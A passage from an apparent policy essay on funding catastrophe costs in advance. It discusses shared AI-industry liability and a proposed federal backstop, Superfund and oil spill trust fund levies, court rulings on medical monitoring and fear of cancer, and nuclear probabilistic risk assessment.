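| Nuclear accidents | Number of large reactors | No |
| 2023 bank failures | Uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 | No |
| Failed insurers | Premiums collected in the state | No |
| Friedman's proposal | Computing power, model size and revenue | Only if the company also shrinks |

Friedman thinks shared liability would also calm the race between AI companies. It might help them reach an agreement, but without one it could intensify the race. In Tan's model, the fear of catastrophe doesn't slow two rivals who suffer equally whoever causes it. Ordinary liability at least puts the cost on the company that went first. Sharing the bill more evenly would bring the companies closer to the situation Tan describes.

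American nuclear utilities were also unusually well placed to cooperate. Most sold power in separate regions at prices set by regulators, so they had little to lose by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods, which would make it harder to let a rival's engineers inspect them. Friedman points out that large law firms insure each other even though they compete. This suggests that rival AI companies could share costs, but inspections could also require them to show each other how they build their products, which law firms don't have to do.

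There are also far fewer leading AI companies than reactors. Each member of a small group has more to gain from watching the others, but the group can't raise as much money. Friedman compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Ten companies paying $20 billion each could cover the damage from the hurricane but only about 1% of the cost of the pandemic. An AI disaster might also destroy investors' confidence in all ten at once. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme does nothing if courts don't hold the company that caused the disaster liable.

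The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wants federal backing for the industry. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) responds to insurers that have begun excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Among other measures, the paper calls on Congress to prepare a scheme modelled on Price-Anderson. Using rough figures from an industry report, it describes about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, then federal money above that.

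CSIS describes the government as standing behind both private layers of the nuclear scheme. That was closer to the truth in 1957, but for large reactors today, Congress is committed only to considering what to do. A firm federal promise would therefore give AI companies something that most nuclear operators no longer have, and CSIS doesn't propose charging for it. It argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers prove able to cover AI, because it would never pay out. But a free guarantee is a subsidy even in years when nobody claims, as deposit insurance shows.

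The bottom layer would also be hard to fill. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. Congress could start with whatever insurers would sell, as it did with the $60 million in 1957, but the industry pool would then have to start paying at a much lower level of losses.

CSIS sensibly wants to collect data on AI incidents before Congress commits any money, because without it nobody could tell how large the federal layer should be. Such data would help insurers price everyday mistakes, though it might not help much with pricing a catastrophe that has never happened. Congress could require AI companies now to share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them, and decide later whether taxpayers should cover any losses beyond the industry's share.

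## The case for a flat levy on hazardous products

A flat levy collects money before any harm occurs. The state charges the same amount on every barrel of oil or ton of a chemical and puts the proceeds into a fund for cleanup and victim compensation. A retrospective assessment bills the industry after the harm, when it can least afford to pay and some companies may have closed or moved their assets.

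Suppose each of the 100 plants in the earlier example makes a million tons of product a year. A levy of $9.50 a ton raises $950 million a year, so after ten years the fund holds $9.5 billion. Together with the $500 million the owner at fault can pay, that covers one disaster. A company that leaves the industry in year nine has already paid for nine years. Officials can set the rate by deciding how large a fund they want and how soon, without estimating the odds of an explosion or arguing about which plant is more dangerous.

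The fund needs permission to borrow because a disaster could happen before it is full. If each of the 100 plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will explode during the ten years it takes to fill the fund. If a disaster happened at the end of year three, the fund would have $2.85 billion. It could borrow the other $6.65 billion and repay it from the next seven years of levies (a little longer with interest).

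The United States has built two funds in this way, one for contaminated land and one for oil spills.

### How Superfund pays for abandoned sites

Congress created the first fund, known as Superfund, in 1980 to deal with thousands of sites that industry had contaminated, in some cases before any law forbade it. The companies that produced or transported the waste, and the site's owners and operators, are liable for the clean-up, and the fund pays where none of them can. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks them to do the work. If they refuse, the agency cleans up the site and sues them for the cost (EPA, 2025).

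Money from settlements goes into an account reserved for the site concerned. EPA had collected more than $8.8 billion this way by September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). But more than half of the 1,343 sites on its priority list had no settlement money available, and those sites depend on the taxes and on whatever Congress adds.

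The law lets the fund pay for a full clean-up only at a site that is on the priority list and not on federal land. The state must contribute 10% of the cost, or at least half if the state or a local government ran the site. The fund can pay for short emergency jobs anywhere, without a state contribution. It doesn't pay for damage to wildlife and other natural resources, though polluters remain liable for it.

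The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) describes the fund's original taxes. Refineries and importers paid 9.7 cents a barrel on oil, and chemical makers paid between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals. Congress chose those 42 because manufacturers make many other chemicals from them, which let it tax the whole industry at a few points. From 1986, large companies of every kind also paid a small tax on their income.

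All three taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. The government had spent the proceeds by 2003, and general taxes then paid for most of the program. By 2021, 49 sites were waiting for construction money. A law passed that year brought back the chemical taxes at double the old rates, from July 2022 until the end of 2031. A 2022 law permanently restored the oil tax from January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, rising with inflation to 18 cents in 2026. Congress cleared the backlog of sites with part of a separate $3.5 billion from general revenue, not with the levy.

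### What the Superfund taxes have raised

At first, the new taxes raised far less than the government expected. The table shows the money available to the EPA in each fiscal year, which ends in September. Companies paid that money the fiscal year before, so the $1.61 billion for 2026 was raised in fiscal 2025.

| Available in fiscal year | Chemical taxes, forecast | Chemical taxes, actual | Oil tax, forecast | Oil tax, actual | Total, actual |
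|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.69 billion | $473 million | $858 million | $732 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2025 | $1.15 billion | $557 million | $1.02 billion | $905 million | $1.46 billion |
| 2026 | $697 million | No separate figure | $895 million | No separate figure | $1.61 billion |
| 2027 | $745 million | Not yet known | $967 million | Not yet known | Not yet known |

In *Superfund tax shortfall*, Bogardus and Borst (2024) asked officials and trade groups why the chemical taxes had fallen short. The Treasury replied that early estimates for a new tax are often wrong. A chemical distributors' group blamed complicated and unfinished tax rules. It also wondered whether importers had stopped bringing in some products, though it knew of no member that had. The Treasury's explanation looks better now, since its forecast of the 2026 total was within 1% of the actual figure.

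A flat levy avoids having to argue about which firm is riskier, but it can lead to disputes over what a product contains. An imported product is now taxable if the listed chemicals make up more than 20% of its weight or value, down from 50% under the old law. Importers therefore have to find out what is in a product that somebody else made.

More than half of the new revenue has replaced other funding. Before the taxes returned, Congress gave the program roughly $1.2 billion a year. For 2026 it provided $283 million, so with the $1.61 billion from the levy the program has about $700 million more than before, not adjusting for inflation. That is good for taxpayers, but it pays for fewer extra clean-ups than the full $1.61 billion would. Money may not be the main constraint on clean-ups. Susan Bodine, who ran the EPA's waste office under President George W. Bush, told Bogardus and Borst that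 the agency was failing to spend what it had. Budget records in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* list another $1.2 billion of tax money that the EPA carried into fiscal 2026 without having committed it.

In February 2026 two Republicans, Senator John Barrasso and Representative Mike Carey, introduced the Pay Less at the Pump Act, which would again abolish the Superfund oil tax. *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax* (Borst, 2026) reports that the sponsors defend the bill as a way to make energy cheaper. The Senate bill went to committee and will lapse unless Congress acts before its term ends in January 2027. Repeal would save drivers little, because the tax is 18 cents on a 42-gallon barrel, or less than half a cent a gallon. Superfund would lose more than half of its tax revenue.

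### How the oil spill fund works

Superfund mostly pays for old contamination, while the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is closer to saving up for a disaster. Congress set up the trust fund in 1986 but began collecting its tax on oil only in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The rate was 5 cents a barrel at first and reached 9 cents in 2017.

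The Coast Guard runs the fund, which pays for the government's response to a spill, restoring natural resources, and losses such as damaged property and lost earnings. Payments can start at once, while lawyers are still arguing over who is to blame, and a quick response can keep a small slick from growing. In OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*, for example, budget officials release extra money for cleanup after an explosion at the Smitty Supply Company in August 2025.

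According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one incident, including no more than $750 million for natural resource damage. Without a new vote of Congress, it can spend only $150 million a year. The government then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the spill and returns what it recovers to the fund, which bears the loss if they can't pay.

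The fund grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024. That is enough for six spills at the maximum of $1.5 billion each, but the maximum is low for a catastrophe. After the Deepwater Horizon rig spilled more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP and the other companies responsible paid about $67 billion. BP could afford to pay, but if a company with $500 million in assets caused a similar spill under the present limit, only $2 billion would be available from the company and the fund together. The fund could not spend its other $8.1 billion on the spill.

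### The same tax for a good ship and a bad one

Suppose two tankers each bring a million barrels of oil into an American port. One is well run and has a double hull, so a gash in the outer hull won't necessarily release oil. It has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $500 million spill on the voyage. The other is decrepit, with a single hull and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same spill. The expected harm is $50,000 for the first voyage and $500,000 for the second.

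At 9 cents a barrel, the tax on each cargo is $90,000. That is almost twice the expected harm from the safe voyage and less than a fifth of the expected harm from the dangerous one. Replacing the dangerous ship with a safe one would prevent $450,000 of expected harm per voyage without changing the tax. The taxpayer often can't make that decision, because refineries and importers pay the tax on incoming oil while the shipowner decides what to spend on the hull and crew. The United States dealt with hulls through a 1990 law that phased out single-hulled tankers.

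The levy discourages use of the product only slightly. If oil sells for $90 a barrel, the 9-cent levy is 0.1% of the price. If a 1% price rise cuts oil use by half a per cent, the levy prevents the sale of one barrel in every 2,000. The chemical rates run from $0.44 a ton for potassium hydroxide to $9.74 for acetylene. This gives manufacturers some reason to choose chemicals with lower rates, but a careful acetylene maker pays the same per ton as a careless one.

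The oil spill fund may even weaken the incentive to be careful. Federal law limits what many spillers owe, and a company that has paid more than its limit can ask the fund for the difference. The fund then acts as insurance against the largest losses, with a premium that doesn't rise with the risk. Deposit insurance with flat premiums gave banks a similar incentive to take more risk.

Superfund does strengthen deterrence a little, because some of the tax funds enforcement against polluters. In fiscal 2025 the EPA put more than $216 million of the receipts into enforcement. This spending makes companies with money more likely to face a bill, but it adds no deterrent for companies that can't pay.

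### Oil pays for clean-ups that mostly exclude oil

The oil tax supplied 62% of the Superfund tax money available in 2025, yet Superfund law (CERCLA, passed in 1980) mostly doesn't apply to oil because its definition of a hazardous substance excludes petroleum. EPA interprets this exclusion to cover crude oil, the products separated from it, and hazardous substances that occur in it naturally, such as benzene, according to its *Specific substances excluded under CERCLA petroleum exclusion*. Superfund law can therefore cover benzene leaked from a chemical plant but not the benzene in leaked crude oil. Other laws deal with oil leaks, and the oil industry pays for those clean-ups separately, for instance through a tax of 0.1 cents a gallon on motor fuel for leaking underground tanks.

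The oil tax is easier to explain as a convenient source of money than as a charge for the damage oil does to Superfund sites. Congress had a reason for taxing oil, since many of the chemicals at contaminated sites come from petroleum and oil companies can be liable for them like anyone else. But the tax on chemicals already covers many of those chemicals, and most crude oil ends up as fuel.

The oil spill fund has the opposite gap. In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided that the spill tax doesn't apply to crude from oil sands, a heavy oil mixed with sand and clay, but the fund still pays to clean up spills of this crude. Several bills in the current Congress would tax it.

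These mismatches matter more for fairness than for the size of the funds. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, complained in E&E News' *Inside the push to revive industry Superfund fees* that Superfund taxes shift the burden away from those directly responsible. The EPA pursues the polluter first, so the complaint is wrong where the polluter can pay. It is correct where the polluter has gone bankrupt, but then somebody else has to pay for the clean-up. In a 2010 letter quoted in Environmental Business International's *EPA seeks reinstatement of Superfund taxes* (2010), the EPA's head, Lisa Jackson, said the taxes would make those who profit from hazardous substances contribute. This is a decent reason to charge the industry rather than taxpayers in general, and it doesn't require the charge to match anyone's risk.

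### When the fund is full

The oil spill tax expired on 31 December 2025. The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed that only the 18-cent Superfund tax would apply to oil in 2026 unless Congress changed the law. *Trump and Congress Just Gifted Big Oil a Multimillion Dollar Stocking Stuffer* (2025), an opinion piece on the website QOSHE, put the lost revenue at about $500 million a year.

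Whether the lapse was a mistake depends on the purpose of the tax. If the tax was meant to keep enough money ready for spills, the fund can manage without it for now. The fund earned $362 million in interest in fiscal 2024, more than it had been spending each year. Another billion dollars would not help the victims of a single huge spill unless Congress also raised the $1.5 billion limit. But if the tax was a price on risk, letting it lapse was a mistake, because a barrel of oil is no less likely to spill when the fund is full. Congress made the same mistake with deposit insurance in 1996, when it stopped the FDIC from charging most banks.

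The government has described the tax as a price on risk. Trafigura, a commodity trader, exported about 50 million barrels of American oil between 2014 and 2017, paid more than $4 million in spill tax, and sued to get it back. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows fees for government services. The government argued that the charge was such a fee, in effect an insurance premium, since companies that export more oil create more risk and pay more. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States*, Judge Ho (2022) ruled that it was a tax, because the money also funded things, such as university research, that exporters had not bought in any ordinary sense. He didn't decide whether the comparison with insurance was sound.

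The comparison is partly right, because shipping twice as much oil in the same kind of ship probably creates about twice the risk. But a car insurer that charged by the mile and ignored the driver's record would miss much of what makes one driver more dangerous than another. The court's ruling created another gap, because oil being exported can also spill in American waters. One of the three judges dissented and another agreed only with the result. The U.S. Department of Justice (2022) said it would keep defending the tax in other parts of the country.

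Congress may well bring the tax back, as it did in 2006 and 2020. In June 2026, when the tax was still not in effect, The Tax Adviser's *Fuel tax expirations and new refund provisions require IRS guidance* described another revival as possible. Bills in the previous Congress would have made the tax permanent at 10 cents a barrel, and campaigners such as Flow Water Advocates want it restored (*Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)*).

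The best defense of such a levy is that it raises money before anyone knows who will need it. For that purpose, the levy can be flat and can stop once the fund has enough, provided that liability or safety rules give firms reason to be careful. It also has to restart before the fund runs short. The U.S. oil spill tax lapsed at the end of 1994, and Congress left it off for eleven years. In 2006 the fund held less than half of the $1 billion that the law then allowed it to spend on one spill. A rule that restarted the tax whenever the balance fell below a set amount would work better than an expiry date that Congress chose years earlier.

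## The case for letting exposed people recover before they fall ill

Superfund pays to clean up poisoned land, but not to compensate people who drank poisoned water. Congress left them out deliberately in 1980 and asked a study group for ideas. The group proposed a no-fault compensation fund, but Congress still hadn't created one in 1987, when the Supreme Court of New Jersey had to decide in *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* what courts could offer instead.

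People can usually sue over a poison only once they are ill. By then, the polluter may be bankrupt and the cause may be hard to prove. If people could sue after exposure but before illness, liability would become a kind of advance charge for the risk, paid to the people at risk rather than to the state or an insurer.

*Medical Monitoring* (Garner, Kornman and Coats, 2000) distinguishes three claims that exposed people might bring. The claims are easy to confuse because a single exposure can give rise to all three.

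| Claim | What the person must usually prove | What the defendant pays |
|---|---|---|
| Increased risk | That the disease is more likely than not to develop | Damages for the disease before it appears |
| Fear of disease | A present physical injury, or in some states a high chance of disease or malicious conduct | Damages for distress |
| Medical monitoring | Significant exposure, and a need for tests that doctors would not otherwise recommend; some states also require a present injury | The cost of the tests |

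The person must also prove that the defendant exposed them wrongfully, usually through negligence. A careful firm therefore usually pays nothing, whereas a risk tax would charge it for any danger that remained despite its care.

### Contaminated wells in New Jersey and California

Jackson Township opened a landfill in the early 1970s and ignored the safety conditions in its permit. At least 36 contaminants reached the water of 339 residents, and four of the chemicals were known to cause cancer. The residents sued for payment for their increased risk and for yearly medical checks, not for any existing illness.

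The residents' toxicologist testified that their risk of cancer had gone up, but he couldn't say by how much because nobody knew how the chemicals acted together. The court agreed that the increased risk was an injury but refused to award anything for it. It did restore the jury's award of $8,204,500 for medical checks, an average of about $24,000 per resident. A lower court had struck out that award, reasoning that a risk nobody could measure might be too small to matter.

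The higher court answered that the tests cost money whether or not the disease ever comes. It borrowed an example from an earlier federal case, in which a motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks a man down. The man lands on his head, and the hospital runs expensive tests that find nothing wrong. The motorcyclist should obviously pay for them. Whether medical checks are reasonable depends on the extent of the exposure, how toxic the chemicals are, how serious the disease is, how much more likely it has become, and whether early diagnosis helps.

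The court also thought that these awards would deter polluters, because polluters would have to pay when their link to the exposure is easiest to prove. This partly fixes the problem that delay causes for ordinary liability. Residents who fell ill later could still sue for the illness itself.

The township's special legal protection as a public body influenced the decision. But two years later the same court, in an opinion by Stein (1989), reached a similar result in a case against private asbestos companies. Roger Mauro already had asbestos-related damage, but he couldn't collect for his increased risk of cancer without showing that cancer was reasonably probable.

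Justice Baxter (1993) wrote the Supreme Court of California's ruling on fear of cancer in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* Firestone had promised not to send toxic liquids from a tire factory to a landfill that didn't accept them, but sent them anyway. It adopted a proper disposal policy in 1977, but a production manager dropped it to save money. Four neighbors later found the chemicals in their wells. The trial judge awarded them $800,000 for fear of cancer, $142,975 for monitoring and $2.6 million in punitive damages.

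The higher court accepted that someone with a 20% or 30% chance of cancer could reasonably fear it. But for policy reasons, it decided that people without a present injury generally can't recover damages for that fear unless they are more likely than not to develop cancer. It made an exception for firms that act with malice, fraud or oppression, and thought Firestone's conduct qualified. Even then, the risk itself must be substantial, so doubling a one-in-a-million risk would not be enough.

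The court allowed recovery for monitoring on much the same terms as New Jersey, and it sent the awards for fear and punitive damages back to the lower court. The neighbors had won $200,000 each for fear and about $36,000 each for monitoring, so the type of claim greatly affected how much Firestone might owe.

### Railroad workers and asbestos

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) concerned Michael Buckley, a pipefitter who removed asbestos insulation in the steam tunnels under New York's Grand Central Terminal. He and the other pipefitters came out so covered in dust that people called them "the snowmen of Grand Central." The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley's experts put his added risk of death at 1% to 5%, but he had no symptoms.

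He sued under a federal law for injured railroad workers. The court held that he could recover nothing for fear unless he developed symptoms. It also rejected his claim for a lump sum to cover monitoring, which he estimated at $950 a year for 36 years. It left open whether a more limited remedy, such as a supervised fund that reimburses people for tests, might be acceptable.

Justice Ginsburg would have allowed the monitoring claim. She favored a standard other federal judges had used, which requires the worker to show a significant exposure, a significantly higher risk of a serious disease, a need for medical tests different from those an unexposed person would get, and a benefit from detecting the disease early.

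West Virginia went further two years later, when its highest court allowed people without symptoms to claim the cost of monitoring in *Bower v. Westinghouse Electric Corp* (McGraw, 1999). The elements of the claim resemble Ginsburg's, but West Virginia doesn't require early detection to lead to a useful treatment (Day on Torts, *Medical Monitoring*). Justice Maynard (1999) dissented, arguing that the law required a physical injury and that the court had no authority to invent a new claim. By 2004 he accepted the ruling as settled law, but he explained in an opinion that year that he had at least opposed letting people spend the money on anything other than tests.

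In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court again considered claims for fear of cancer in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers*, which is unrelated to the New Jersey wells case. Six former railroad workers had asbestosis, a noncancerous scarring of the lungs. By five votes to four, the court let them recover for fear of cancer as part of the suffering caused by their asbestosis. They had to show that the fear was genuine and serious, but not that cancer was likely. So a worker with mild scarring can recover for this fear, but a worker without scarring can't, even if their chances of cancer are the same.

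This is a convenient line to draw, but it has little to do with the size of the risk or how frightened anyone is. The California court had made much the same objection in 1993, when it declined to require a physical injury before people could recover for fear.

### Where the states disagree

The argument is now mostly about medical monitoring. Bryant (2006), in *Two Recent Decisions Advance Post-Buckley Trend Rejecting Medical Monitoring*, saw a trend of courts rejecting it after the Supreme Court's 1997 Buckley decision, and cited rulings from a federal court in Texas and a state court in New Jersey.

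Vermont and New Hampshire differ on whether exposed people can sue for medical monitoring before they fall ill. In 2022 Vermont's legislature passed a law that lets them sue when the owner of a large facility has wrongfully exposed them to a toxic substance. In 2023 New Hampshire's Supreme Court refused to recognize such claims in *Brown v. Saint-Gobain Performance Plastics*, a case about a factory's release of PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical. A company with plants in both states could therefore have to pay for monitoring in Vermont but not in New Hampshire for the same kind of exposure.

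A statute has some advantages over a court ruling. A legislature can decide which facilities to cover and what people must prove, and firms know the rule before they release anything. A court that recognizes a new claim usually applies it to an exposure that happened years earlier, so its ruling can encourage care only among firms that expect other courts to do the same.

### Ten thousand people and a 1% risk

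The purest advance charge a court could order is payment for risk alone. Suppose a factory exposes 10,000 people to a chemical, giving each an extra 1% chance of an illness that would cost them $1 million. About 100 people will fall ill from the exposure, so the expected harm is $100 million, or $10,000 per exposed person.

If the factory's owner pays everyone exposed $10,000 now, it spends $100 million. If it waits and pays $1 million to each person who falls ill, it spends about the same, ignoring interest. (With interest, a smaller payment now would be enough if the illness is twenty years away.) The owner has the same incentive to take care either way, as long as it expects to be solvent and to lose the later lawsuits. Paying now divides the money among everyone exposed instead of giving it only to those who fall ill.

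| Arrangement | Each healthy person receives | Each sick person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for risk now | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment after illness, owner still solvent | Nothing | $1 million |
| Payment after illness, owner bankrupt by then | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100 million into a protected fund now, for the sick | Nothing | About $1 million |

If the owner goes bankrupt before anyone falls ill, people who have already been paid for the risk keep their $10,000. But 99% of the money goes to people who never become ill, and the 100 who do are each $990,000 short of full compensation.

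Exposed people could in principle use the $10,000 to buy insurance that pays $1 million if they fall ill. But an insurer would want to cover its costs and would worry that the most heavily exposed people would be the most eager to buy. Many people would spend the money on other things.

A payment for risk charges the owner the right amount only if it replaces the later claim. If exposed people can accept $10,000 and still sue for their full loss when they fall ill, the owner pays $100 million now and another $100 million later, twice the expected harm. Deducting the $10,000 from each later award only lowers the total to about $199 million. If accepting the $10,000 ends their claim, those who fall ill bear the rest of their loss.

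The protected fund looks better than either. It secures the money while the owner can still pay and reserves it for the people who need it. It works much like an assurance bond, except that a court imposes it after the exposure and its size depends on the estimated risk.

The case for paying early is strongest when nobody can tell whose illness the factory caused. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people would have developed the disease anyway. With the 100 cases the factory causes, 300 people will fall ill, and the chance that the factory caused any one case is a third. Courts traditionally require each plaintiff to show that the factory more likely than not caused the illness, so all 300 would lose and the owner would pay nothing. Under a charge for the risk, the owner would still pay $100 million. A fund could use that money to pay each of the 300 about $333,000. This would overpay the 200 who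 would have fallen ill anyway and underpay the other 100, but the owner would pay for the harm it did.

The New Jersey court acknowledged that denying damages for increased risk might leave some residents with no compensation at all, because they might never be able to prove what had made them ill. It invited the legislature to address the problem.

### The courts' reasons for refusing

Claims could flood the courts. In 1997 the Supreme Court cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. Testing all of them at Buckley's $950 a year would have cost about $20 billion a year. Ginsburg replied that few of those people could prove that an employer had negligently exposed them to a known hazard and substantially raised their risk. She added that an employer could avoid claims by providing the tests itself. The majority doubted this because courts usually don't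 reduce damages for help that a victim gets from elsewhere.

The class of claimants can be enormous. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia heard a monitoring case on behalf of some 270,000 current and former smokers, in which the jury sided with the tobacco companies. A large class is a reason to expect expensive litigation, but not necessarily large awards.

The courts also feared that payments to healthy people would leave too little for sick ones. Buckley wanted $34,200 over 36 years. The Supreme Court noted that a group of asbestos manufacturers had settled claims from people who were actually injured for an average of about $12,500. (That understates what some of them received, because they could also claim against companies outside the group.)

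A serious objection to paying everyone for risk is that it can leave too little for the people who fall ill. If the factory's owner has only $60 million, dividing it among all 10,000 exposed people gives each $6,000, while saving it for the 100 who fall ill gives each $600,000. But the objection holds only if the money will still be there when they fall ill. If the owner is likely to be bankrupt in ten years, refusing the early claims doesn't save anything for the sick unless someone puts the money out of the owner's reach.

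The third difficulty is deciding how much risk should count. The California court worried that one jury would award damages for fear of a 2% chance and another would not. The New Jersey majority saw no guidelines for putting a price on a disease that might never occur. Requiring a chance above 50% gives a clear answer, but someone with a 49% chance gets nothing while someone with a 51% chance may recover for the whole disease.

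Paying in proportion to the risk would remove the sudden jump in compensation. Someone with a 1% chance of the $1 million illness would receive $10,000, and someone with a 5% chance would receive $50,000. Courts would still want a minimum claim size, since it makes no sense to spend $5,000 on lawyers and experts to settle a $1,000 claim.

Justice Handler dissented from the Supreme Court of New Jersey's refusal to compensate exposed people for their risk of illness. He pointed out that courts already award damages for harm to reputation and invasion of privacy, which nobody can measure precisely either. The majority answered that those wrongs have already happened by the time of trial, but Handler thought the same was true of the exposure.

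He was right that the exposure had happened, but that doesn't establish how much it raised the risk of illness. Experts can sometimes estimate the increase. In a case the California court cited, an expert testified that exposure to a chemical had raised one man's chance of bladder cancer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. In Jackson Township, the expert couldn't offer even a rough estimate. The refusal therefore makes more sense for the Jackson wells than as a rule for every exposure.

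### What monitoring charges for

Monitoring avoids much of this difficulty, because doctors can price a test without knowing the exact chance of disease. For the same reason, the cost of monitoring is a poor measure of risk. At $950 a year for 36 years, monitoring the 10,000 people exposed by the factory would cost $342 million, more than three times the expected harm of $100 million. If the exposure had given each of them a 5% chance of illness, the expected harm would be $500 million, but monitoring might still cost $342 million. If the risk were slightly too small to justify tests, the owner would pay nothing.

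So monitoring gives a firm a reason to expose fewer people, or to keep each exposure below the level at which doctors recommend tests, but little reason to make a serious exposure somewhat less dangerous. With these numbers, the tests cost more than all the illness they might prevent. They are much easier to justify when the disease is fatal, because people value their lives at far more than $1 million. This is why it matters whether early diagnosis helps, and why West Virginia's more relaxed approach is hard to defend on cost alone.

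If the money is paid as a lump sum, people can skip the tests and keep it. A fund that reimburses them, which the New Jersey court recommended for later cases against public bodies, spends money only on medical care. But if half the people never come for testing, the firm pays roughly half as much, which weakens deterrence. The court preferred to protect the residents' health and the township's budget. A court that cared mainly about deterrence might make the firm pay the full expected cost and direct any leftover money to research or treatment.

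### Is risk itself a harm?

A risk tax doesn't require an answer to this question, because the state can charge for danger simply to discourage it. But a person who sues normally has to have lost something, and it isn't obvious what the 9,900 people who stay healthy have lost.

Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher, argues in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) that risk is not in itself a harm. A figure like 1% usually describes how often something happens in a group, and each person belongs to many groups. A woman exposed to a chemical might have a 1% chance of illness as a resident, 3% as a smoker and 0.5% as someone with a particular gene. If her biology already determines whether the chemical will make her ill, the 1% reflects what nobody yet knows about her. If it will, she has suffered something much worse than a 1% risk, and if it won't, the chemical has done her no harm.

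Claire Finkelstein disagrees in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). She argues that being at risk of a bad outcome is itself a harm, even if the outcome never happens, because good prospects are part of what makes a life go well. Almost anyone would pay to avoid a 1% chance of cancer, which suggests that the risk itself makes them worse off.

But the willingness to pay may only reflect ignorance. Someone who knew she was among the 9,900 would pay nothing. It is also odd to think that exposure harms a person who never learns of it and dies of old age. Perry seems to have the stronger argument when a risk passes without any effect. But many risks affect even people who never fall ill. They pay for tests, turn down jobs, worry, or find that nobody will buy their house. These are ordinary losses, and courts can compensate people for them without deciding whether the risk was a further harm.

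Toby Handfield and Trevor Pisciotta offer a way around the dispute in *Is the Risk-Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (2005). They defend the philosopher David McCarthy's proposal that people should be liable for the risks they impose. Negligence law makes people pay only when harm follows, but this can still be a way of paying for the risk, because the duty to pay is itself worth something to the person at risk. If someone has a 1% chance of falling ill, a reliable promise of $1 million if they do has an expected value of $10,000.

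That depends on the promise being good. If the factory's owner has an even chance of going bankrupt before anyone falls ill, the promise is worth only $5,000, and the owner has paid for half the risk. It could make up the difference in cash, or back its promise with insurance or a bond. The second is usually better for the people exposed, because it gets the money to those who fall ill. (Whether paying makes it acceptable to impose the risk is a separate moral question.)

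### Dangers that have not reached anyone

The people who brought these claims had all been exposed. The residents of Jackson had drunk the water, and Buckley had breathed the dust. The neighbors of the $10 billion plant face a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year, but no chemical has reached them and no doctor would recommend tests. Under the cases above, they have no claim, however large the expected harm.

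Courts can sometimes order a firm to stop before anyone is ill. The New Jersey court cited a 1975 federal case in which judges made a mining company reduce the waste it put into the air and Lake Superior, even though they couldn't say that illness was more likely than not. But in that case, too, the waste was already reaching people.

Early recovery therefore suits a factory that leaks a little poison every day far better than one that might explode. After an explosion, survivors who had breathed the fumes could ask for monitoring, but they would compete with the injured and the families of the dead for the owner's $500 million.

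## Can engineers measure the probability?

The plant's neighbors can't sue over a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, so a charge for that danger has to come from a tax or a premium. Setting the charge requires an estimate of the probability, a problem nuclear engineers have worked on for half a century. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, uses how often a plant's parts fail and its staff make mistakes to estimate how often the whole plant will fail. The result is usually a core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the nuclear fuel.

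### From a power cut to damaged fuel

Nuclear fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down, and the pumps that cool it usually need electricity. An analyst might therefore start with a loss of outside power and ask what else would have to go wrong before the fuel overheated. The analyst then draws the answers as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a machine or a person could succeed or fail.

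Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years on average. It has two backup generators, each with a 1-in-50 chance of failing when needed. If both fail, an operator has a few hours to connect a spare power supply, with a 1-in-10 chance of failing.

| After the power loss | Calculation | Yearly odds | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 1/20 × 2,499/2,500 | About 1 in 20 | Safe |
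| Both fail, but the operator restores power | 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 9/10 | About 1 in 56,000 | Safe |
| Both fail, and so does the operator | 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 | 1 in 500,000 | Damaged |

The core damage frequency from this tree is 1 in 500,000. A real assessment has thousands of paths, starting from burst pipes, fires and other problems, and the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

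The generator's 1-in-50 chance would come from a second diagram, a fault tree, which lists the ways a generator can fail (a flat battery, a blocked fuel line) and combines their odds. These estimates have a solid basis because plants have enough pumps and generators for engineers to count how often they break. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), a defense of the method by NRC staff, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues report that the failure rates in past assessments broadly matched those counts.

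Multiplying the generators' 1-in-50 chances of failure to get 1 in 2,500 is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose both are in the basement, and once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the outside power and disables both generators. If the operator still has a 1-in-10 chance of failing, the flood adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage each year, making the total 51 times the original estimate. Even a flood that comes once in 10,000 years would make the total six times the original estimate.

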